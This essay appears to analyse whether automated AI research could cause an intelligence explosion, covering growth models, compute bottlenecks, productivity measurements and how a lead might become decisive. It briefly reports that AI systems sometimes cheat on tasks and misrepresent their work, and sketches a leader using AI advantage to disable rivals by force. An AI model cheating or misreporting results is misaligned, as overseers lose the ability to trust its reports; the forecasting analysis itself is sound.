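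A small change in the exponents can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. In both of the following cases, efficiency starts out doubling every six months and the stock of chips is fixed. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, efficiency rises 32-fold in 1.8 years, and by then progress is twice as fast as at the start. After 3.25 years, efficiency has risen 100,000-fold and progress is ten times as fast. Mathematically, efficiency becomes infinite after about 3.6 years. If λ is instead 0.4 and β is 0.6, efficiency takes about 3.6 years to rise 32-fold, and by then the pace has halved to one doubling a year.

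The timing depends on the difference between λ and β, so the same ratio r can give different timings. With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.2, r is still 1.5, but efficiency would take 7.2 years to become infinite instead of 3.6.

The model also has less to do with intelligence than its use suggests, because A measures efficiency. Ord describes the result as a labour explosion, in which there are many more researchers of the same quality. He regards this as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

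### What researchers have estimated

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research. When efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. If both double in a year, r is 1.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for three subfields of AI. It uses the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and compares it with earlier measurements of how fast software in each field had become more efficient. The central estimates run from about 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% ranges are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. The range for reinforcement learning includes both cases worked above, the runaway and the fade.

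Ho and Whitfill don't put much trust in these numbers. Counting papers in one subfield misses ideas that came from another. For example, the networks behind modern language models use a type of shortcut between layers that was developed largely in computer vision. The output data are also poor, because they are just a single average rate of progress over many years.

Their second method uses OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. In natural logarithms, the company's spending on compute grew by about 1.3 a year and its staff by 0.85. Weighting compute at two thirds and staff at one third gives research input growth of about 1.15. Software efficiency grew by about 1.1, so r is about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. This method leaves out the research that OpenAI borrowed from universities. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would raise r.

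Chan and colleagues used the three subfield estimates to work out how quickly progress might accelerate. Averaging them gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If software efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, and progress reaches ten times its starting pace after about 17 months.

The value of λ in this calculation is suspicious because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. The usual form of the model assumes that duplicated work keeps λ at or below 1. If r stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months when λ is 1 and about 44 months when λ is 0.5. The calculation also requires efficiency to rise more than 350-fold without hitting a bottleneck or a ceiling, and Chan and colleagues state that they assume no bottleneck.

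They discuss other errors that could make estimates of r too high or too low. Companies were rapidly adding chips during the period the data cover, so some of the progress credited to software may have depended on the chips, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low.

A more basic problem is that the standard model treats quantity as a substitute for quality, which implies that enough first-year students could do better AI research than the best researcher alive. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, avoids this by separating two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency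 improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the AI workforce doesn't grow and the same compute has to cover more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). The capability estimate combines the length of tasks AI can complete with data on how long research tasks take people. On these data, each doubling of that length lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied all the inputs. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain and the model leaves out the compute that experiments need.

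The estimated return on research effort depends heavily on which measurement of software progress is used. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year. If software efficiency has improved 3.2-fold a year, as falling prices for a fixed level of performance suggest, the return is 1.36. The lowest of the four measurements Tadepalli considers is about 9% a year, which would make the return about 0.1. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of software progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

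AI doesn't yet do all the research, but the feedback might already be strong enough to sustain an acceleration. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress would accelerate without more chips or staff if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. The index combines results from many tests into one score. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

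Engineers at Anthropic have reported that AI makes them four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. Even a fourfold productivity gain, spread over the 16 points by which models had improved since early 2025, comes to only 9% a point. But this average could hide a rising trend. If the whole gain came from the last eight points, it would be 19% a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the return to keep rising as models improve, so these past gains are a weak guide to next year's.

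### Whether experiments would hold research back

The model so far includes only the thinking part of research, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. A data centre full of AI researchers might produce thousands of good ideas a day but have enough chips to test only a few.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the chance of an explosion depends heavily on whether thinking can replace experiments. If it easily can, for instance because better researchers choose better experiments, an explosion still depends on the original condition that λ exceeds β. If it can't, a fixed stock of chips caps research output however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then set off an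 explosion without AI's help.

They studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek balanced compute and researchers between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond to such a change by buying much more compute for each researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. The elasticity of substitution measures this. A value above 1 means that one input can replace the other fairly easily, and 0 means that they are useful only in fixed proportions.

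Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 when they measured compute directly. They then assumed that progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models had grown so fast that each such experiment was becoming more expensive relative to researchers' pay. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0. The same data therefore support an intelligence explosion or rule it out, depending on whether researchers can learn about large models from small experiments.

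The data are too limited to show which assumption is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. They warn that this fixed ratio could make the estimate based on large experiments badly wrong, because it implies that the number of such experiments stays constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, or nine times as much as the final training runs. The two figures may define research differently, but the gap shows how little outsiders know about the most important input.

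Ho and Whitfill also consider an intermediate case, where the elasticity is exactly 1. More AI researchers then always help, but the effective r is the original r multiplied by labour's share of research spending, which they put at about a third. Their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and only the very top of the range for language models would stay above 1. I think this is a more serious problem for the software explosion than the uncertainty in r itself, because it would make all three favourable estimates unfavourable.

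A bottleneck can still allow a large acceleration before it takes hold. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought gives an example where the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute is about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress about 30 times as fast. If the two inputs have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.5 would lower that limit to 2 times.

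In the comments on that post, a reader objected that the ratio of researchers to compute has already changed by several orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson found this persuasive evidence against a strict limit from raw compute, but less persuasive if the scarce input is experiments at close to full scale.

Another reply to the bottleneck argument is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) points out that this has happened in the past, so the same chips could run more and more experiments. That holds for experiments on models of a fixed ability. But better algorithms also make the next model better for the same compute, and if researchers need to experiment on models near the new frontier, each experiment takes as large a fraction of the chips as before.

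Software progress may also depend on adding chips. Tadepalli describes a study in which researchers retrained older kinds of model with and without later innovations. The innovations raised efficiency nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. If companies had stopped adding chips in 2012, most of that gain might never have appeared.

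Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. Better algorithms raise capability only until their quality matches the available compute. However, researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because companies were scaling up and had a reason to look for them. With a fixed stock of chips, automated researchers would look for other kinds of algorithms, and nobody knows how much they would find.

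### How large a burst could be before it fades

If r is below 1, progress eventually slows down. Automation could still have a large effect, because the research workforce could jump in size when AI becomes able to do the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's compute could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems. The leading companies now employ thousands.

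If the workforce grew 1,000-fold at once in the earlier fading case, where λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, progress would immediately become about 16 times as fast. Efficiency would double in eleven or twelve days instead of six months. The pace would then fall as ideas got harder to find, but it would not return to its original speed until efficiency had risen a millionfold. Some other limit would surely stop progress before then. A process that fades in the mathematical sense could therefore give a leader as much advantage as an explosion would.

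The need for experiments greatly changes this result. If labour counts for only a third of research input, the same 1,000-fold jump makes progress about 2.5 times as fast. Progress returns to its original speed after about eleven months, by which time efficiency is roughly seven times as high as at the start. The size of this initial burst depends on how well a huge workforce could use a fixed stock of chips, and it may matter more for a race than whether r is 0.9 or 1.1.

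These figures also extrapolate the model far beyond the evidence for it. Economists developed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill note that the model puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so an infinite number of brilliant researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. In reality, they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed an alternative in which the current level of software limits how much progress extra researchers can add at any moment, so a sudden increase in the workforce can't produce an equally sudden jump in software. Ho and Whitfill think this solves the problem but is harder to fit to data. If Trammell is right, the 16-fold acceleration estimated above is too high even without a shortage of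 chips.

Progress could also come in spurts because AI improves some parts of the work and not others. Suppose automated research can reduce only one half of the computation a model needs. Even if it eliminates that half, the total falls by only 50%. Cunningham and colleagues consider such spurts very likely, because AI is better at work whose results are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, than at work such as designing a new kind of model.

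### If chips improve too

All of this holds the stock of chips fixed, which makes an explosion harder. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) assumes that half of recent AI progress came from additional compute. If so, once companies stopped adding chips, software would have to improve twice as fast as it does now just to maintain the recent pace of overall progress.

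AI could also help design better chips and build more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining an acceleration by itself, compared with 65% for improvements in chip technology and 80% for growth in chip production. These figures are judgements rather than calculations, but the order makes sense because additional chips can run more experiments as well as more AI researchers, which eases the shortage most likely to stop a software explosion.

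*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors in which progress in one helps the others, along with an economy that spends part of its growth on more research. In this model, feedback loops that are each too weak to cause explosive growth alone can cause it together. In the paper's simulation, complete automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity, meaning growth to infinity in finite time, within six years. Tasks that AI can't yet do don't prevent this if automation advances quickly enough.

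The main difference for a race is that an acceleration driven by software alone would be faster and less visible to rivals. New software can be used in research almost at once, but chip factories and data centres take years to build. An acceleration that depended on building them would give rivals time to notice and respond, and would favour whoever controlled chip production.

### How long each round takes

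The infinite growth in the standard model depends on the assumption that improvement is continuous, with each gain in efficiency immediately making the researchers better at finding the next. Real AI research goes in rounds, because someone has to design a system, train it and put it to work before it can help build its successor. A training run for a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

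Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and proves that it decides whether a singularity is possible. Two conditions have to hold:

- The lengths of all the rounds, continued for ever, add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition.
- Capability grows without limit as the rounds continue.

If rounds take 1 year, then half a year, then a quarter and so on, infinitely many of them fit into two years. If they take 1 year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit, although each round is shorter than the last. In that case, even larger gains per round can't produce infinite progress by any given date, because only finitely many rounds will have finished and each will have added a finite amount. When the Zeno condition holds, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, adding the same amount each round is enough for progress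 to grow without limit within that time.

Generation time therefore has to shrink quickly towards zero, which Ord thinks is highly unlikely. AI might change the software around a model in seconds, but this software is a small part of what makes AI better, and the gains would soon run out if the model stayed the same. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

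Even a short generation time greatly changes the accelerating case worked earlier, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4. Suppose each round takes three months and the first raises efficiency by 41%, which matches the earlier starting pace of one doubling in six months. After three and a half years, efficiency in the continuous version is about 44 million times its starting level and close to becoming infinite. With three-month rounds, it is about 3,900 times its starting level. That is still far more than the 128-fold rise that a constant pace would give, but efficiency is no longer about to become infinite.

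In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simpler example, in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster. Suppose speed doubles after two years. The AI researchers, who run on these computers, now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite. In the standard model's terms, Solomonoff assumed that λ is 1 and β is 0, so improvements never get harder to find.

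Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because factories and tests need at least that long. The first four doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, so after three and three quarter years computers are 16 times as fast. From then on their speed doubles every three months, which is 16-fold growth a year. That rate is much higher than at the start, but it no longer rises. After four years computers are 32 times as fast as at the start.

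Ord thinks an actual explosion might follow a similar course. At first, human researchers produce steady exponential growth. As AI takes over, the rounds get shorter, and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds are as short as they can be, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, provided each round still improves AI by the same percentage. Finally, AI approaches one of the ceilings and progress levels off.

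A lead would probably become most dangerous during the middle two of these phases, and neither requires a singularity. Ord stresses that a tenfold speed-up would deliver as much progress each year as humans would make in a decade, even if the shape of the progress curve never changed.

### Why early measurements can't settle it

Ord shows mathematically that researchers can't calculate from the first months of automated research whether an explosion has begun, unless they assume the shape of the rest of the curve. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on the growth rate at every level of capability, including levels nobody has reached, and returns could strengthen or weaken along the way. The standard model leaves out this possibility because it assumes that λ and β never change.

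For example, suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. In the standard model, that pattern would mean a singularity was coming. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would always stay finite.

Returns above 1 are still evidence for an explosion, and returns below 1 are evidence against it. Ord argues that this evidence is limited, especially because the measurements are rough and small differences near the borderline lead to very different futures. He also recommends looking at whether returns are rising or falling, and at how quickly and how far generation time can shrink. He suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

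## How to measure whether AI is taking over AI research

Outsiders can't yet measure the returns to research inside an AI company or the time each round of improvement takes. The public evidence is mainly company figures on how much work AI does, tests of AI on research problems, and estimates of how long a task AI can finish alone.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic has published the most detailed company figures. AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic approved in January 2025 and over 80% by May 2026. Chan and colleagues also report that the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart reproduced by Willison (2026).

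These figures leave little doubt that AI has changed how researchers work, but they are much weaker evidence about the pace of progress. One reason is that AI writes code nobody would otherwise have written. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If AI wrote 80% of that, people still wrote 1.6 times as much as before. In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of software errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save four years of research, because nobody would have spent four years on them.

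The 26% figure is also hard to convert into speed. Suppose it refers to the time people would have needed for the work, and that supervising the AI takes no time. The staff then finish everything in 74% of the time, so they are about 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 90% of the work, they would be ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Each extra percentage point therefore adds far more speed when the share is already close to 100%. The 26% also leaves out AI's help with work that people still direct closely.

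In a note for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, Kwa (2026) tried to estimate how much more productive Anthropic's researchers are if they produce eight times as much code. Assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he found that every standard economic model he tried implied they were more than twice as productive. In a simple case, if code counts for a third of what goes into research and everything else stays the same, eight times the code doubles output, because the cube root of eight is two. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, and the assumption about quality is doubtful. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

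Asking the staff avoids the problem of counting code, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research employees was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI. It asked about value because someone may use AI to quickly build a dashboard that wasn't worth building before. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the answers as ranging from 1.4 to 2 times.

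METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. A METR trial had found that the AI tools of early 2025 made experienced programmers slower.

### From faster staff to faster progress

Even a perfect measure of staff productivity would not by itself show how much AI progress had sped up, because research needs computing power as well as people. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress through productivity alone would take roughly ten times the gain it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a productivity gain of about 40-fold, but guesses that fivefold would be enough. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, a real fourfold gain would make progress about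 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's guess and 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate.

Cunningham and colleagues show what a company would have to measure to find out whether an acceleration can sustain itself. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × research gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency > 1

They put the first at about 1, because software efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which tripling efficiency adds about seven points. An acceleration can then sustain itself if seven more points of capability triple the amount of effective research, which is the threshold of roughly 15% per point described earlier. The average since early 2025 has been at most 9% per point.

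Testing this condition requires measuring how much more research a company gets done when it replaces one model with the next, keeping its staff and chips the same. No company has published that measurement. The share of code that AI writes is not a substitute, because AI could already write nearly all the code while each better model added little to research. In that case, progress would be faster than without AI but would not keep accelerating.

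If a company divides its budget efficiently, the share it spends on running AI researchers indirectly indicates how much its research depends on them. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that one more point on the index is as useful as having roughly 15% to 30% more copies of the same AI. The threshold is reached when running AI researchers takes up about half of all research spending if the figure is 30%, or practically all of it if the figure is 15%.

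These percentages are rough because the evidence on copies dates from 2023, but a regulator could ask for the spending share. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. It didn't disclose the starting share, so the current one could still be small.

Cunningham and colleagues also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. The answers would be subjective, but they would help show whether a shortage of experiments is about to hold back automated research.

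### Measuring the pace itself

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best available attempt to measure the acceleration directly. METR studied the company for 11 weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and using internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

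*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

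METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

A doubling of pace doesn't by itself show that AI is improving AI. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, when AI did very little research. That acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning. A new training method can therefore produce an acceleration as large as the one METR measured. METR's comparison period begins at about the time of the 2024 acceleration, so the recent doubling comes on top of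 it.

The acceleration may also be confined to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in three, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. The fourth, an index based on a test called WeirdML V2, showed a steady trend. The test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training hasn't focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for this test, so it could easily have missed a change.

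This would fit what Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration. AI could keep getting better at improving algorithms, which would keep the research loop going, while improving more slowly at the much wider range of work that matters to an economy or an army.

### Tests of original research

AI already beats people at some research tasks where the goal is fixed and the result is easy to score. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 its model averaged a threefold speed-up, and in April 2026 a newer one reached 52-fold. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

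That result probably exaggerates how much AI can add to research at the frontier, where people have already found the easy improvements. The Decoder describes a METR experiment based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version from March 2026 and let them spend up to $10,000, but the models made only small contributions. By then, human contestants needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1% of speed, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

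AI has also done well on at least one open research question. Anthropic had a group of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, work on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

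AI can also complete a modest research project from start to finish. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops generally have lower acceptance standards than the conference itself, so this is weak evidence that AI can produce research that changes how leading models are built.

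Other evidence is less favourable. Trehan and Chopra's *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026) draws lessons from four attempts at autonomous research, far too few to estimate a success rate. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it found weaknesses both in research taste (the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing) and in carrying the ideas out. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2025), in which AI-generated ideas for AI research received high ratings compared with human ones, but a high rating doesn't show that an idea will work.

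AI also still fails at some everyday research work. OpenAI's GPT-6 can't complete some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps in its judgement about which goals to choose. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems also sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work.

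Misrepresenting results is the failure that matters most for full automation. A system that makes many mistakes can still do research if it recognises them and tries again. But if people can't trust its account of its results, they have to check them, and the research can go only as fast as they can check.

Some evidence suggests that AI's judgement is improving. Anthropic took 129 moments from research sessions where a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked its models to suggest a next step. Its best model in November 2025 made a suggestion better than the researcher's 51% of the time, and its best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. The comparison favours the models, because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong and used another copy of Claude as the judge. But the selection was the same for both models, so it doesn't explain the rise.

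These weaknesses would slow progress more if much of it comes from new ideas. Anthropic argues that large conceptual advances in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, AI could speed up research considerably without having any large new ideas.

### What the mathematical proofs add

The mathematical results of autumn 2026, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, make it hard to argue that AI simply lacks originality. In October, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof behind Alman and Vassilevska Williams's *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), which refuted two standard assumptions about how hard certain computing problems are.

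In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the fastest way to multiply two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). OpenAI also released solutions to the two big open problems in optimisation, as Sophie Huiberts describes them in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026).

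Some of these results contradicted what most specialists believed, so AI can't have reached them by repeating the prevailing view. At least one came from a model that its developer hadn't released, so tests of public models may underestimate what the leading companies can already do.

Testing an idea can cost far more in AI research than in mathematics. Suppose a system has one good idea in every hundred attempts. In mathematics, a proof checker can reject the other 99 at little cost. If testing each idea in AI research takes a $1 million training run, finding the good one costs about $100 million. The same creative ability would then produce many theorems but few better AI systems. The difference between the fields is much smaller for ideas that researchers can test on small models.

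Mathematicians had also stated these problems precisely and agreed that they were important. An AI researcher has to decide which problem is worth working on, and may not know for months whether the choice was good. The proofs are therefore strong evidence that AI can surpass people at the parts of AI research that resemble mathematics, such as finding a faster algorithm for a defined calculation, but weaker evidence that it can surpass them at choosing a research direction or judging an ambiguous experiment. They are still some evidence of this, because skills learned on checkable problems partly carry over to other work, as Yin and colleagues found for conversation.

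A famous theorem may do little for AI itself. The October result lowers one exponent from 2 to 1.9992. Even for a problem with a trillion inputs, that would save only about 2% of the steps, before counting any extra computation the new method needs.

### Task time horizons

Many forecasts use METR's time horizons, which compare AI with people by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, records how often a model succeeds, and fits a curve to the results. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. If h is this horizon and t is the length of a task, the curve has the form

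odds of success = (h/t)^b

where b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so if b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* argues that the 80% figure is more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review.

The 50% horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. Anthropic reports that it was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute spending and companies can no longer expand it so quickly.

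METR has since had trouble finding long enough tasks, and could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Published horizons could therefore level off because the tests are too short, and people could easily mistake this for a stall in AI progress.

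A model could have an unlimited time horizon and still be worse than people at some tasks. The 50% horizon is unlimited when the model's success rate never falls below 50%, however long the task. A model that succeeded on 70% of tasks at every length, from five minutes to five months of human work, would meet that condition, but it would fail 30% of the five-minute tasks, which a skilled person would almost always complete.

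Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Claude's 800 software fixes amounted to four years of human work, at a time when the longest measured time horizons were around 16 hours. This was possible because the fixes were separate tasks. A four-year scientific project is harder because later decisions depend on earlier ones, and a mistake in the first month may not show until the third year. If a project has ten steps that each succeed 80% of the time, and nobody notices the failures, the project succeeds about 11% of the time. If the system can detect each failure and try again, the project may succeed almost every time.

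METR's tasks favour systems that can test their own work, because they come mainly from software engineering, where success is clearly defined and such testing is possible. A model could complete all of them and still be worse than a good researcher at deciding which experiment to run, or worse than a good general at planning a campaign.

### Which outcomes remain open

The measurements count most clearly against one of the four outcomes set out at the start, a stall before human-level knowledge work. Improvement on well-defined tasks has sped up, and Anthropic reports that Claude already matches or outperforms skilled people at running well-specified experiments. Progress could still stall before that level if reaching it requires judgement that current training can't supply. The best evidence for this is the large gaps that Anthropic still finds in Claude's choice of goals.

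AI has already gone well beyond human level in mathematics, so it can no longer plateau just above human level in every field. It could still plateau there in work that is hard to check, such as research strategy, management and diplomacy.

The measurements are least useful for telling whether an acceleration will end early or continue deep into superintelligence. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But an acceleration could last longer than that and still fade. In a note on their paper with Cunningham's other co-authors, METR (2026) researchers write that none of the evidence for a bottleneck is overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

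Tracking how much each new model adds to research would provide better evidence. If the gain stayed above 15% per index point for several models in a row, after controlling for staff and chips, an early end to the burst of progress would become less likely. If the gain fell while AI's share of the work kept rising, that would suggest the burst was starting to fade.

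## How to work out the size of a lead and whether it would be decisive

Faster AI research gives one actor a decisive advantage only if it puts that actor far enough ahead of its rivals for long enough. Judging this means converting a lead in months into a gap in AI capability, then working out whether that gap would let the leader dominate the world.

### From a lead in months to a gap in capability

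Suppose a follower is three months behind the leader and improves its AI along the same path. If AI research has run at ten times today's pace for the past three months, the leader's systems are ahead by 30 months of progress at today's pace. That is a large gap, given that the METR time horizon of Anthropic's models grew from minutes to half a day in only 24 months.

The gap in capabilities takes time to open. Suppose the leader's research speeds up tenfold overnight and the follower's does the same three months later. The gap starts at three months of progress at the original pace. It widens by nine more each month, because the leader makes ten months of progress while the follower makes one. It reaches 30 months of progress when the follower also speeds up, and stays there as long as both keep the same pace. When the leader's capabilities level off, the follower keeps improving and catches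 up three months later.

Suppose a leader is three months ahead of its rival, and each one's research speeds up tenfold for six months once it reaches the same point. The gap grows to 30 months' progress. When the leader's progress stops, the rival closes half of the gap in six weeks and all of it in three months, so the leader has to use its advantage before then. If domination takes a gap of at least 20 months' progress, the leader has a large enough gap for about five months, from near the end of the second month of its acceleration until one month after its progress stops. If research speeds up only fivefold, the gap never exceeds 15 months' progress, which is too small.

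The standard growth model gives a similar result for a gradual acceleration. In the accelerating case worked through earlier, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, a three-month lead makes the leader's software 1.4 times as efficient as the follower's at the start and 14 times as efficient after three and a quarter years. In the fading case, with the two exponents swapped, the leader's software is only 1.2 times as efficient after about 3.6 years, so the follower nearly catches up in capability even though it is still three months behind.

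The leader could also stop the follower from catching up. Amadori and colleagues describe a leader that shuts down every other AI programme by threat or force, which would make its lead permanent. This might take a smaller lead than dominating the world would, since the leader would only have to disable its rivals' data centres and laboratories. But an attack on a nuclear power's most important technology could start a nuclear war, so the leader would still have to deal with its rival's deterrent.

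### How far ahead the leaders are now

Most public estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found the date when a closed model first matched each open model's score on an index of AI progress. On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

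Kimi was only 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November. Its lag has grown by a day each day since, because no better open model has replaced it. Other major open models since 2024 were also roughly two to six months behind at release, with no clear trend.

Open models may lag further behind the frontier in hacking than they do overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October 2026, whereas open models were an average of four months behind overall between January and May. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

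US government testers at CAISI found the opposite pattern for the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which was about as good at hacking as an American model from February 2026 but similar overall to one from December 2025. A change of tests could therefore explain why a model appears to lag by two months in one field and three in another.

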